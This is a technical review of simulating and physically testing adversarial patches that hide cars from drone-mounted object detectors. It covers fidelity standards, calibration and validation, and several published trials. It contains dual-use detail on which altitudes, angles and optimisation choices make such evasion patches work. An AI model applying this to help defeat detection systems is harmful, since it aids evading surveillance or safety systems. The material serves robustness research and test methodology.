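If a drone flies over a car at an altitude of 30 metres and 10 metres per second, with its camera kept pointed at the car, the viewing angle is within 60 degrees of vertical for about 10 seconds but within 10 degrees for only about 1 second. The model would therefore have several seconds to detect the car from angles at which the patch almost never works. With a camera fixed straight down, the model would have much less time, and the same patch would be more of a threat.

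Shrestha and colleagues found no clear relationship between viewing angle and attack success for the four detectors. RetinaNet's failure rate was 0.032 with the patch and 0.026 with the control at 15 degrees, and 0.055 and 0.054 at 65 degrees. The flight example therefore applies to the segmentation model and cannot be used to estimate how long a patch would hide a car from a detector.

In a *closed-loop* simulation, the model's output affects where the drone flies next, which can help or hurt the attacker. If the drone circles an uncertain object, it sees the object from the side, where the patch is weak. But if it descends for a closer look, it might move from an altitude where the patch succeeds 4% of the time to one where it succeeds 69% of the time. A simulation can capture these effects only if it includes the drone's response. Its results should include how many vehicles the system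 never reports, how long it takes to report the others, and how many false alarms it raises per flight.

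## How faithful the simulation must be

A simulated flight produces precise numbers even if it is unrealistic. How realistic it must be depends on what the team wants to find out. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines validation as determining how accurately a model represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses". A virtual car park can therefore be accurate enough for one test but not another. A team measuring how many pixels a roof patch covers from 40 metres needs the right dimensions and camera, but can leave every surface grey. If the team also wants to know whether glare will wash out the patch at noon, it must model the gloss of the paper and the position of the sun.

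When a simulation, such as a digital twin, replaces live test data, the US Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) requires the test agency to accredit it for a specific use. If someone wants to use it for another purpose, the agency has to check whether the earlier validation still applies.

### Four standards of fidelity

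A simulation of an adversarial patch can be faithful in at least four ways:

| Standard | How to check it | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The images look real | People compare rendered and real pictures | Demonstrations and finding obvious mistakes |
| The sensor values match | Software compares pixels in matched pictures | Finding faults in the simulated light or camera |
| Attacks or defences rank in the same order | The team ranks them in simulation and in physical trials | Choosing which ones to fly |
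| Success rates match | The team compares the rates condition by condition | Estimating the risk in a real flight |

Matching sensor values is a stricter test than looking real, but it doesn't guarantee that a detector will respond in the same way. Adversarial examples show that a difference too faint to see can change a detector's output. Rendering errors aren't designed to mislead a detector, but a patch optimised in the simulator may depend on them to work. Larger errors can also be harmless. If the whole image is slightly too bright, the detector may still find the same cars.

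The difference between matching ranks and matching rates is easiest to see with numbers. These success rates are invented:

| Patch | In simulation | In physical trials |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The patches rank in the same order in both columns, so a team that can fly only one patch would correctly choose A. But suppose a buyer will accept the detector if no patch hides more than 25% of the cars. The simulation would lead the buyer to reject a detector that passes in physical trials. Dividing the simulated rates by a constant would not correct them all, because the simulation overstates patch A's rate by a factor of 2.5 and patch D's by a factor of 5.

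A matching order is also weak evidence when there are few patches. Three patches fall into the right order by chance one time in six, and four patches one time in 24. If two patches have nearly the same physical success rate, small simulation errors can put them in the wrong order.

Industrial engineers make a similar distinction. The industry association prostep ivip (2025) lists four credibility levels for simulations. The lowest is "Trend Behavior" and the next is "Quantitative Predictions".

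An attack's success rate can also match in simulation and outdoors for the wrong reason. Suppose a patch hides 30% of cars in both settings, but an ordinary marking of the same size hides 25% in simulation and 5% outdoors. The pattern itself then adds 5 percentage points in simulation and 25 outdoors. To detect this, a team has to compare simulated and outdoor results for clean images and the ordinary marking as well as for the patch.

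### Finding out which details matter

Sensitivity analysis measures how much each input contributes to changes in a model's output. In the simplest form, a team varies one factor, such as camera height, holds everything else fixed and records how the success rate changes. A crude model is enough for any factor that barely affects the result.

How much a factor could distort a prediction also depends on how well the team knows its true value. For a small error,

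$$\Delta y \approx \left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\right| u_i$$

where $y$ is the predicted success rate, $x_i$ the factor, $u_i$ the likely error in its value, and $\Delta y$ the resulting error in the prediction.

Besides altitude and angle, Shrestha and colleagues varied the time of day in their tests of SegFormer-B0:

| Factor | Range | Highest success rate | Lowest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
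| Altitude, camera close to vertical | 19 to 63 m | 0.691 at 19–30 m | 0.036 at 50–63 m |
| Nadir angle, all altitudes | 0 to 70° | 0.289 within 10° | 0.000 beyond 60° |
| Time of day, all viewpoints | Morning, midday, evening | 0.174 in the morning | 0.108 in the evening |

The control marking had a success rate close to zero at every altitude and angle, so the declines come from the optimised pattern rather than from covering part of the roof.

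Between the two lowest altitude bands, the success rate fell from 0.691 to 0.182 over about 10 metres, or roughly 0.05 per metre. If a team knows the drone's altitude to within 20 centimetres, the error in the predicted rate is about 0.01. If it simulates evening light for a morning flight, the error is about 0.07. Errors in the simulated light could therefore distort the prediction more than small errors in altitude, even though altitude has a much larger effect overall.

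Changing one factor at a time can miss interactions. Light may matter a lot at 20 metres, where the patch often works, and hardly at all at 60 metres, where it almost always fails. A team that tests light only at 60 metres would wrongly conclude that it can ignore light.

The choice of model had an even larger effect than a moderate change of angle. At near-vertical viewing angles, the patch's success rate ranged from 0.01 to 0.88 across the segmentation models. A team should therefore run the network that the real system uses before refining the scene.

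### Does lighting matter less than geometry?

Shrestha and colleagues suggest that viewing geometry, rather than lighting, is the dominant factor over the range they sampled. That fairly describes their simulated images, but there are several reasons not to extend it to real flights.

The most serious limitation is that the simulated sun never lit the patch, because the software added the patch to the finished picture. The sweep therefore shows how the model performed on differently lit cars, but not what happens when a shadow falls across the patch or sunlight reflects off it.

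The ranges tested also favoured geometry, because the altitude roughly tripled and the angle went most of the way from vertical to horizontal, while the weather stayed clear. Heavy cloud, fog or dusk might have had a much larger effect.

Averaging over all viewpoints makes the effect of light look smaller still, because more than half of the views came from angles beyond 30 degrees, where the patch rarely worked. Across the three times of day combined, its success rate was 7.4% between 30 and 40 degrees and lower at steeper angles. If light changed the success rate by the same proportion everywhere, the low-altitude success rate of 0.691 would range from about 0.59 in the evening to 0.95 in the morning.

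The views from the three times of day are not matched. There are 367, 1,036 and 397 of them, and GeoPatchCity does not show every vehicle from every viewpoint at every time. Some of the difference between morning and evening could come from a different mix of vehicles and heights, which might make the effect of light look larger or smaller than it is.

All the images came from one renderer. Shrestha and colleagues checked its camera geometry with markers, but they report no similar check of its lighting. If the renderer makes morning and midday look too much alike, lighting will seem unimportant. No parameter sweep inside a simulator can correct for this, because a sweep measures only how the simulator responds.

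However, in Lou and colleagues' photographs of a model car, one printed camouflage worked well in normal light but was nearly useless in low light.

### What happened with road signs

*REAP* provides older evidence from ground level. It contains 14,651 road signs in real street photographs and adds patches to them digitally, matching each patch to the light on its sign:

$$P_{lit} = \alpha P + \beta$$

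Here $P$ is the brightness of a point on the patch, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Software sets $\beta$ to the 20th percentile of the sign's pixel values and $\alpha$ to the difference between the 80th and 20th percentiles. If those percentiles are 0.55 and 0.15 on a dim sign, $\beta$ is 0.15 and $\alpha$ is 0.40. White areas of the patch drop to 0.55 and black areas rise to 0.15, so the patch loses more than half of its brightness range.

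Leaving out this step raised the attack success rate by 23 percentage points on the detector YOLOF and by 14 on Faster R-CNN. Replacing the full perspective warp with simpler geometry had a much smaller effect. This need not contradict the GeoPatchCity result, because the two tests varied different things. *REAP* compared more and less accurate ways of fitting a patch to a sign in the same photograph, while GeoPatchCity moved the camera. Distance may well have a huge effect on a patch even if a small error in its perspective does not.

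*REAP* also compared its photographs with a simpler test, common in earlier research, that pastes a drawing of a sign onto a random background. The table shows attack success rates for a 10-by-10-inch patch. Adversarial training means training a detector on images that contain such patches.

| Detector | Simple synthetic test | *REAP* photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | 43.9% | 5.1% |
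| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% |
| YOLOF, adversarially trained | 73.4% | 12.7% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% |
| DINO, adversarially trained | 22.6% | 0.1% |

The synthetic test gave higher patch success rates than the photographs did for every detector, and it also got some comparisons wrong. It made the adversarially trained YOLOF look as vulnerable as the ordinary Faster R-CNN, although in the photographs the patch was three times as successful against Faster R-CNN. It also made adversarial training look less useful, cutting the success rate on YOLOF by about a sixth, compared with two thirds in the photographs. Across the 11 types of sign, the two tests' results had no clear relationship.

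These gaps could come from the patches as well as the test images, because each test used patches designed on its own kind of image. The photographs also cannot fully replace physical trials. In a comparison with 44 photographs of real patches, the typical error in brightness and colour was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison measured the patches' position and pixel values, but not how often they fooled a detector. *REAP* therefore provides good evidence that its sensor values are fairly close, but not that its success rates would hold on a street.

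PADetBench, the later benchmark by Lian and colleagues, simulates sunlight on both the attack and the object, and can move the sun through a full day while the camera and object stay still. A similar set-up with more overhead views would allow the matched lighting test that GeoPatchCity lacks, although the results would still depend on how well the simulator models light.

### Many rough simulations or one detailed copy

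Domain randomisation means varying a simulation's settings at random over a wide range instead of trying to get each one exactly right. Developers mainly use it to train networks, hoping that the network will handle real images as one more variation. Shrestha and colleagues describe their random print stage as a narrow version of the idea. They have not tested whether varying the renderer's other settings would bring simulated and physical results closer together.

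The same approach can be useful for testing when a team does not know an important setting. Suppose, in another invented example, that nobody has measured how glossy a printed patch is. A detailed copy of the car park with one guessed gloss value predicts a success rate of 0.40. Fifty rougher versions with different gloss values give rates from 0.05 to 0.60. The rough versions are more informative because they show that the team needs to measure the gloss before trusting any prediction. If all fifty had given rates between 0.35 and 0.45, the team could have skipped the measurement.

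Randomisation in training worked for Camus and colleagues, whose radar networks did slightly better after training on nine kinds of simulated ground than on the best single kind.

Testers may vary a simulation setting because it varies in reality or because they do not know its value. NASA calls the first kind of uncertainty aleatory and the second epistemic. The light over a car park changes from day to day, so a simulation should include that variation. The gloss of a particular sheet of paper has one value, and varying it only makes up for a missing measurement. If the measurement is easy, it is better to take it.

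Random variation also has limits. The average success rate depends on the range of conditions the team chooses, so adding more foggy scenes could lower it without any change to the patch. Choosing each setting independently can produce impossible scenes, such as a noon sun with evening shadows. More samples reduce random error but not constant error, such as the error from a renderer that cannot produce glare. The Department of Defense requires validation reports to estimate the two kinds of error separately.

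Extra variation does not always improve a patch either. In *REAP*, adding random colour changes or noise while designing the patches changed the share of missed signs by at most 1.1 percentage points. This may be because the photographs used to design the patches already varied in lighting.

One detailed copy of a known site is better for predicting a success rate there under measured conditions. A wide range of simpler scenes is better when the site is unknown, or when the question is whether a patch or defence works across many places.

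### Calibration and validation

Calibration means adjusting a simulation's settings so that its results agree better with real data. Validation means checking the results against reality. The Department of Defense does not allow teams to validate a simulation with the data they used to build or adjust it, because a simulator with enough adjustable settings can match almost any handful of flights even if those settings are wrong.

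For a patch test, published standards suggest a procedure like this:

1. **Set the question and the acceptable error.** The Department of Defense wants this done at the start, before anyone has seen the results. A ranking of patches may tolerate large errors in the rates, while an estimate of risk may need to be within 0.05.
2. **Measure the inputs.** These include the size of the car, the lens, the camera noise, the printed colours and the gloss. NASA also requires a record of units and coordinate systems. Checking the coordinate systems matters in practice, as the 40-metre offset in GeoPatchCity shows.
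3. **Calibrate on some physical trials.** The team adjusts only the settings that it could not measure directly.
4. **Predict trials that the simulation has not seen.** The team writes down its predictions before flying. Another frame from a calibration flight does not count as unseen. The new trials should include different vehicles and conditions, and at least one patch designed in the simulator, since such a patch may depend on a rendering flaw.
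5. **Record every error.** This includes errors for clean images and the size-matched control.
6. **State the range of valid use.** NASA calls this the domain of validation, meaning the set of inputs for which the simulation agrees acceptably with the real data.

The following invented results show how the last three steps fit together. The error is the physical rate minus the simulated one.

| Condition | Purpose | Simulated | Physical | Error |
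|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m, sun | Calibration | 0.51 | 0.50 | −0.01 |
| 50 m, sun | Calibration | 0.11 | 0.12 | +0.01 |
| 35 m, sun | Validation | 0.28 | 0.25 | −0.03 |
| 35 m, cloud | Validation | 0.31 | 0.12 | −0.19 |

The two calibration results are weak evidence of accuracy, because the team adjusted the simulator to match them. The third result supports using the simulation between 20 and 50 metres in sunshine. The fourth shows that the simulation is not valid under cloud. The team could use the cloudy flight to improve the simulator, but would then need another cloudy flight to validate the new version.

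Evidence of small errors like these is convincing only with enough data. The Department of Defense expects a team to calculate in advance how many trials it needs. Suppose a simulation predicts a success rate of 0.30 and the true rate is 0.15. A standard calculation shows that a team needs about 64 independent trials to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that distinguishing their simulated rate of 0.121 from zero would take on the order of 100 pairs of photographs from a fixed viewpoint.

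The physical and simulated conditions must also match closely enough for a direct comparison. Jiang and colleagues describe simulators that replay sensor data and control commands recorded on real flights. A team could use such recordings to render the same camera path, so that it does not mistake differences in the route for simulation errors.

Checking each part separately is useful but not sufficient. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, places more importance on how well the combined system and environment represent reality than on whether a team has validated every component. Correct models of lens blur and image compression can still produce the wrong picture if the software applies them in the wrong order. When physical data are scarce, the Department of Defense allows a team to validate parts in the laboratory, but the connections between them need checking too.

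A simulator will usually produce results well outside its validated range without any warning. A team that has validated a scene from 20 to 50 metres can still render it from 200 metres. The Department of Defense allows some extrapolation from well-established physical laws if the team states the uncertainty. Geometry, for example, gives a reliable pixel count at 60 metres, but it does not predict how the detector will respond to those pixels in haze. A lack of live data may sometimes prevent accreditation for such conditions.

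These standards do not set an acceptable error for patch tests. NASA's standard covers what a team must do and report, but leaves the methods to each field and the acceptance criteria to each project. A NASA handbook (2026) explains how to interpret and adapt the standard.

Changes to the real system can also make a validated simulation invalid. NASA requires the instructions for a simulation to include obsolescence criteria, which describe such changes. For an aerial patch test, these could include a new camera, an update to its image-processing software or a retrained detector. After any of them, the team would have to repeat at least some of the flights.

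## How simulated results compare with physical trials

A team can check a simulated attack by printing the same patch and photographing it from above. Three trials come close to this for vehicles. One used cars in a street and a car park, another used a Jeep in the Californian desert, and the third used die-cast models.

None of the three studies checked a prediction from a fully rendered attack. The first two used patches pasted into photographs, and the third used flat decals warped to fit rendered frames. The results therefore provide more evidence about composites and decals than about complete digital twins.

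### Roof patches and strips around the car

Du and colleagues presented the oldest of these trials at a conference in 2022. They tested a roof patch and a set of three strips on the ground around the car. They filmed the street from a balcony at 40 metres and the car park from a drone at 60 metres.

They measured the digital and physical results differently. Let $s$ be a car's objectness score without the patch and $\hat{s}$ its score with the patch. The average objectness reduction rate (AORR) is the average relative drop over the $n$ cars detected in the clean images. The objectness score ratio (OSR) compares two averages over video frames:

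$$\mathrm{AORR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{s_i-\hat{s}_i}{s_i}, \qquad \mathrm{OSR} = \frac{\text{mean of } \hat{s}}{\text{mean of } s}$$

A strong attack has a high AORR and a low OSR. AORR needs matched images, so the team used it only for the pasted patches.

Subtracting the AORR from 1 gives the average share of the score that remains, which is roughly comparable with the OSR. The two averages are not identical. If one car's score falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and another's from 0.6 to 0.5, the AORR is 42%, which leaves 0.58, while the OSR is 0.53. The table shows the share of the score that remained in each test:

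| Scene and patch | Pasted random pattern | Pasted optimised patch | Printed optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, roof | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.20 to 0.34 (mean 0.27) |
| Street, strips | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.43 and 0.75 (mean 0.59) |
| Car park, roof | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.21, 0.51 and 0.75 (mean 0.49) |

The pasted version of the roof patch predicted its effect in the street well. The printed patch left 0.27 of the score on average over six combinations of car, light and movement, compared with a predicted 0.29. The strips were much less effective than predicted, and were the weaker attack in the street instead of the stronger one.

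In the car park, the printed patches left an average of 0.49 of the detector's score, four times as much as predicted. A digitally pasted random pattern left the same share, so the optimised pattern may have done no more than cover part of the roof. The results cannot settle this, because a random pattern might also have been weaker when printed, and Du and colleagues did not print one.

The grey and white cars appeared in both scenes, parked in the sun. The roof patch reduced their scores to 0.25 and 0.29 of the unpatched values in the balcony footage, but only to 0.51 and 0.75 in the drone footage. The digital tests had predicted a stronger attack in the car park. The greater height may have weakened the patches, but the camera, viewing angle and patches also differed between the scenes.

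An OSR does not show whether the detector missed the car. For a car with a clean score of 0.9, the ratio has to fall below 0.56 to bring the average score under the detection threshold of 0.5. Nine of the eleven combinations of car, patch and conditions had a ratio that low. Single pictures can also be unrepresentative. In one example the team published, the strips cut a car's score from 0.914 to 0.288, a stronger effect than their average on either car.

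### Did the strips really do better in digital tests?

In June 2026, Woo and Lee published new digital tests with the same patch designs, type of detector and street as the earlier study. Their results were similar. The three strips had an AORR of 85.51%, compared with 81.4% previously, and the roof patch had 72.59%, compared with 71.2%.

Woo and Lee's physical results come from Du and colleagues. Their table of physical ratios cites that paper, and all eleven ratios and the total numbers of frames are identical. The two papers therefore provide evidence from only one outdoor trial. The range of 0.197 to 0.343 that Woo and Lee highlight for the roof patch covers only the street. In the car park the ratio reached 0.746.

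The paper attributes the reversal to how each patch affects the image. The strips work by changing the car's surroundings, and a composite image places them exactly where they should be. Outdoors, a small placement error, a change of viewpoint or a partly hidden strip changes how the strips and the car look together. A roof patch moves with the car and stays visible. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment has varied these factors separately. The outdoor evidence for the strips also comes from only two parked cars, both in sunlight, although the roof patch did better on each.

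The choice of measure offers another explanation. Woo and Lee also report the detector's mAP, which was 56.2% without any patch:

| Patch | AORR, no weather in training | AORR, weather in training | mAP, no weather in training | mAP, weather in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 72.6% | 53.8% | 6.0% | 4.1% |
| Three strips | 85.5% | 79.4% | 7.5% | 4.9% |
| Two side strips | 67.4% | 66.5% | 10.9% | 5.5% |

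Measured by mAP, the roof patch was already slightly more effective than the strips in the digital tests, so the ranking did not reverse by this measure.

AORR and mAP can disagree because AORR keeps rising as an attack lowers a car's score, even after the detector has missed the car. If an attack lowers the scores of two cars from 0.9 to 0.45, its AORR is 50%, and the detector misses both cars at a threshold of 0.5. An attack that lowers the same scores to 0.05 and 0.6 has a higher AORR, 64%, but hides only one car. mAP also depends on false alarms and on how well the boxes fit.

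Covering the roof causes much of the drop in mAP here too. A random pattern on the roof reduced mAP from 56.2% to 20.0%, and an optimised pattern reduced it to 6.0%.

### Simulated weather during optimisation

Woo and Lee conclude that optimising a patch under many kinds of simulated weather did not make it work better outdoors and may have weakened the attack. After pasting the patch into each training image, they brightened or darkened the image, added snow, rain, fog or autumn colours, or left it unchanged.

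That is true when measured by AORR, which fell for all three designs. But mAP also fell for all three, so by that measure the patches trained with weather did more damage to detection. The two metrics also disagreed when the test images had weather effects. The experiment therefore does not settle whether weather training helps an attacker, even in digital tests.

Woo and Lee suggest that different kinds of weather pull the optimisation in different directions, and that haze or rain can hide the patch during training. Both would explain the smaller drop in scores but not the lower mAP.

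The simulated weather was also crude. To darken an image, the software multiplied its lightness by a random number between 0 and 1, so about one darkened image in ten kept less than a tenth of its lightness. The software drew fog as translucent white circles and a blur, without calculating how much light the air removes over a given distance. Du and colleagues had also found lower AORR when they trained patches with weather effects, so they printed only patches trained without them. As a result, no outdoor trial compared the two kinds of patch, and neither paper reports flights in rain, snow or fog.

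### The desert trial

A team mostly from RAND got a very different result. For *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues filmed a Jeep Wrangler on a desert property in Kern County, California. They recorded 22 drone videos, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). Their main patches were 4 feet (1.2 metres) square and printed on matte paper. They fixed patches to the Jeep and placed others on the ground along its route.

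Unlike the patches of Du and colleagues, these were optimised to increase the detector's total error. This mainly produced false boxes on the patch and sometimes diverted the detector from real objects elsewhere. A patch could therefore succeed without hiding the Jeep underneath it.

The digital tests used Faster R-CNN detectors trained on three kinds of overhead image. Each pair in the table gives the mAP, averaged over the stricter range of IoU thresholds, and then the average recall. The patches were 320 pixels wide.

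| Training and test images | Clean | Random pattern | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite (xView) | 0.05 / 0.12 | 0.03 / 0.07 | 0.02 / 0.03 |
| Aircraft (COWC) | 0.45 / 0.62 | 0.27 / 0.38 | 0.00 / 0.01 |
| Low-flying drone (OATML) | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.02 / 0.73 |

On the drone images, the patch drastically reduced mAP but hardly changed recall. The detector still found the vehicles, and false boxes probably caused most of the drop in mAP. Even the digital result therefore gave no reason to expect a drone's detector to miss the Jeep.

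Hartnett and colleagues found no outdoor frame in which a patch worked as intended. In their example frames, the patch on the roof attracted no false boxes, and the detector still found the Jeep from the air. They give no success rate or margin of error.

They then checked whether the patches had printed badly. The printed patches attracted many false boxes in close-up phone photographs, but none in a phone photograph of the Jeep with several patches attached. Patches pasted into the desert images also worked. These checks make a faulty print or an unusually difficult background a less likely cause of the failure, and suggest that scale or lighting was responsible.

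One patch tested digitally was 160 pixels wide in satellite images with 30-centimetre pixels, so it represented an object 48 metres wide. The printed version was one-fortieth as wide. The drone's images were more detailed than the satellite's, but probably not by enough to make up the difference. With the 84-degree field of view that GeoPatchCity uses, a 1,920-pixel-wide video frame from 120 metres would show the printed patch only about 11 pixels wide.

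Hartnett and colleagues also tested how sensitive a pasted patch was to resizing. In their example, shrinking it to 89.5% of its original size removed its effect completely. They had optimised only one patch over a range of sizes, from half to double, and it did no better outdoors. They optimised the others without random changes in size, angle or brightness.

Hartnett and colleagues' trial is a poor test of whether simulation can predict physical results, because the simulated and printed patches differed so much in size. Du and colleagues matched the pasted patch roughly to its printed size and optimised it on photographs of the site where they would use it. These choices may account for much of the difference between the two trials. Hartnett and colleagues conclude that patches are not a major threat in the scenario they tested, but acknowledge that better-designed attacks might work.

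### Printed decals on model vehicles

In September 2026, Shrestha and colleagues reported a trial with closer control over size and viewpoint. They printed a patch using only colours they had measured from their printer, and fixed it to two die-cast model vehicles. They took 24 pairs of photographs, with and without the patch, from almost directly overhead, under three kinds of lighting, indoors and on a driveway.

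Each camera distance was converted into an effective altitude, the height from which a full-size vehicle would look equally large. For 21 pairs of photographs, each with one clean image and one with the patch, this altitude was within the simulated range of 19 to 63 metres. The detector RetinaNet found the vehicle in every one of these photographs, so the attack never succeeded.

Its confidence hardly changed either, dropping by 0.024 on average. One of the seven camera poses accounted for nearly all of that, with a drop of 0.150. Without that pose, the average drop was 0.003.

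The three remaining pairs were equivalent to views from below 19 metres. RetinaNet found the vehicle in two of the three clean photographs, and the patch hid it in one of those two, lowering its score from 0.570 to 0.356. Shrestha and colleagues leave this success out of their calculation because of its altitude, and note that their simulated attacks on a segmentation model also worked best at low altitude. But the vehicle's clean score was just above the 0.5 threshold, so a modest drop was enough to hide it.

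RetinaNet's score was at least 0.95 in 20 of the 24 clean photographs. In the team's published sample of successful simulated attacks, the clean scores were between 0.57 and 0.90. The model vehicles in the photographs may have been easier to detect than the simulated vehicles that the patch hid. If so, the patch could have failed on them even if printing and lighting had not weakened it.

The trial could not test the models on which the patch had worked best in simulation. The segmentation model SegFormer-B0 outlined the vehicle well enough in only 5 of the 24 clean photographs, compared with 1,800 of 2,534 simulated views. All five were among the six taken from furthest away. The model vehicles may have filled too much of the frame in the closer photographs, or their materials and proportions may have made them harder for SegFormer-B0 to outline. Shrestha and colleagues recommend checking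 the clean photographs before a session.

### What 21 failures can rule out

If an attack succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that it fails in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance is 5%:

$$p_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 21 failures it is 0.133. At any higher success rate, a run of 21 failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

Shrestha and colleagues compare this bound with a simulated rate of 0.121 for near-vertical views. The trial does not rule out that rate, because it is below the bound of 0.133. Ruling it out would have taken 24 independent failures, which would lower the bound to 0.117, whereas 23 would lower it only to 0.122.

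The calculation treats the 21 pairs as independent, but they show two vehicles from seven camera poses. Several pairs from one pose are likely to succeed or fail together. The table shows how much this assumption matters:

| What counts as independent | Upper bound | Chance of no success if the true rate is 0.121 |
|---|---|---|
| 21 pairs | 0.133 | 7% |
| 7 camera poses | 0.35 | 41% |
| 2 vehicles | 0.78 | 77% |

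The truth is probably between the first and last rows. Shrestha and colleagues calculate margins of error for their simulated results from the number of vehicles, and applying the same standard here would rule out almost nothing.

Leaving out the low-altitude pairs also lowers the upper bound. All 23 usable pairs include one success, which gives an observed success rate of 0.043 and an upper bound of about 0.19, even if every pair is treated as independent.

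Shrestha and colleagues also do not name the model behind the 0.121, which they call the simulated near-nadir rate. RetinaNet was the detector used on the photographs, but they report that none of their four detectors had a success rate above 0.11 at any viewing angle. The comparison may therefore be between a simulated result for one model and a physical result for another.

RetinaNet's success rate over all simulated views was 0.051 with this type of patch. At that rate, 21 independent trials would produce no successes about a third of the time, and ruling out that rate would take 58 independent failures. The size-matched control reached 0.034, so the optimised pattern itself had very little effect for a physical trial to confirm. A trial is much more likely to measure physical transfer if it uses an attack and a model for which the simulation predicts a large effect.

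### What scale models can stand in for

The number of pixels an object spans in an image depends on its length divided by its distance from the camera. A 20-centimetre model car seen from 2 metres therefore spans the same number of pixels as a 4.8-metre car seen from 48 metres, since both the length and the distance are 24 times smaller.

The match extends to the viewing angle, the share of the vehicle that the patch covers and, after scaling, the ground that each pixel covers. Shrestha and colleagues calculated the effective altitudes from the known length of the model cars, so a 5% error in that length would produce an error of about 5% in altitude.

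Other properties do not scale in the same way:

- **Surfaces.** Die-cast metal and its paint can reflect light differently from a real car body. Paper 0.2 millimetres thick on a 1:24 model is equivalent to a sheet nearly 5 millimetres thick on a real car, so its edges can cast relatively larger shadows.
- **Focus.** A camera 2 metres from a model can blur the ground while the roof is sharp. At 48 metres, both are usually in focus.
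- **Air.** Two metres of air cannot reproduce the haze or fog of a real flight.
- **Movement.** A fixed camera has no vibration, and its exposure is easier to control. To imitate a drone that flies at 10 metres per second, a camera over a 1:24 model would have to move at about 0.42 metres per second with the same exposure time.

Shrestha and colleagues also placed the patch on a pickup's cargo bed rather than on a cab or box roof, and it covered 72% of the bed. They compare this with 78% for the simulated box truck's roof, but elsewhere they give the coverage on that truck as about 18%, so it is unclear how similar the two arrangements were.

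Scale models are most useful for checking size, perspective and printing under controlled light. A fixed stand would make it practical to collect the roughly 100 pairs needed for a more precise estimate. The pairs should include many different models. Testing weather, flight and real car paint would still require a full-size trial.

### From synthetic images to real ones

A patch designed on synthetic images might fail on real photographs even before anyone prints it. Zarei, Ward and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Fake it till you break it*. They generated images of pedestrians and vehicles with Unreal Engine, trained detectors on those images and optimised patches against the detectors. They then applied the patches to real images and ran detectors trained on real data, including VisDrone's drone images. Their abstract gives no success rates.

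Such a test changes both the images and the detector. If the patch fails, the cause could be an unrealistic simulator or the usual difficulty of transferring an attack between models. Running both kinds of detector on both kinds of image would help separate these causes.

Yeghiazaryan and colleagues made that comparison for images without an attack. They trained three types of detector on either real aerial photographs of New Zealand or images rendered with PyTorch3D, then tested each on three kinds of image. The numbers are average precision:

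| Detector and training images | Real photographs | PyTorch3D | Blender |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet, real | 93.5% | 94.8% | 91.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, real | 80.3% | 93.3% | 81.7% |
| YOLOv5, real | 96.2% | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| RetinaNet, synthetic | 49.1% | 99.9% | 79.4% |
| Faster R-CNN, synthetic | 59.2% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| YOLOv5, synthetic | 63.5% | 100.0% | 98.0% |

The detectors trained on real photographs did about as well on rendered cars as on real ones, or better. Those trained on rendered cars lost 36 to 51 percentage points when tested on real photographs, probably because they relied on details in the rendered images that real photographs lack. An attack designed against such a detector might disrupt those details and have little effect on a detector trained on real photographs.

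Yeghiazaryan and colleagues optimised their camouflage against the detectors trained on synthetic images and tested it only on rendered vehicles. Its success rate changed considerably between PyTorch3D and Blender renders, and it could change again in real photographs.

A high score on images from a second renderer does not reliably show that a detector will work on real ones. YOLOv5 trained on PyTorch3D images scored 98.0% on Blender images but only 63.5% on real photographs. The Blender images had real aerial photographs as backgrounds, so the appearance of the cars may account for much of the drop.

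Small adjustments to the simulated camera can narrow the difference between simulated and real results. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues blurred rendered vehicles by various amounts before training detectors on them. The detectors did best on real photographs when the blur had a standard deviation of 2.4 pixels, and worse with either less or more. This value might not be the best one for predicting the effect of a patch, which depends more on fine detail.

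### Possible causes of a gap

Shrestha and colleagues name three possible causes if their patch really is weaker in photographs: the simulated light and materials, the printer and paper, and the difference between a model vehicle and a real one. The other trials suggest several more. Each calls for a different test:

| Possible cause | How to test it |
|---|---|
| There is no gap, and the physical sample is too small | Photograph more vehicles from more camera positions |
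| The printed patch has the wrong colours or gloss | Photograph the print, put its measured colours and gloss into the simulation, and repeat the prediction |
| The patch covers a different number of pixels | Measure its width in the physical images and simulate that width |
| The real vehicles are easier or harder to detect | Compare the clean confidence scores |
| The simulated light or camera is wrong | Recreate the physical scene and compare clean and control images |
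| The patch depends on a flaw in the simulator | Test a patch designed on real photographs in both settings |
| The two tests use different models or measures | Repeat both with the same model and the same definition of success |

Several causes of mismatch can act together, and their effects can cancel out. A simulator that makes the patch too bright and the car too easy to detect might still predict the right success rate for one car park but the wrong one for another.

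Shrestha and colleagues could separate some of these causes without another trial by reusing their 21 clean photographs of model vehicles in which RetinaNet found the target. They could warp the digital patch onto each photograph at the position and size of the printed one, then run the detector again. If the digital patch also failed, printing could not be the only reason for the failures, and the vehicles' high clean scores would become a more likely explanation. If it succeeded where the printed patch had failed, the cause would have to be a difference between the two patches, such as colour, gloss, lighting or the way the sheet lay on the vehicle.
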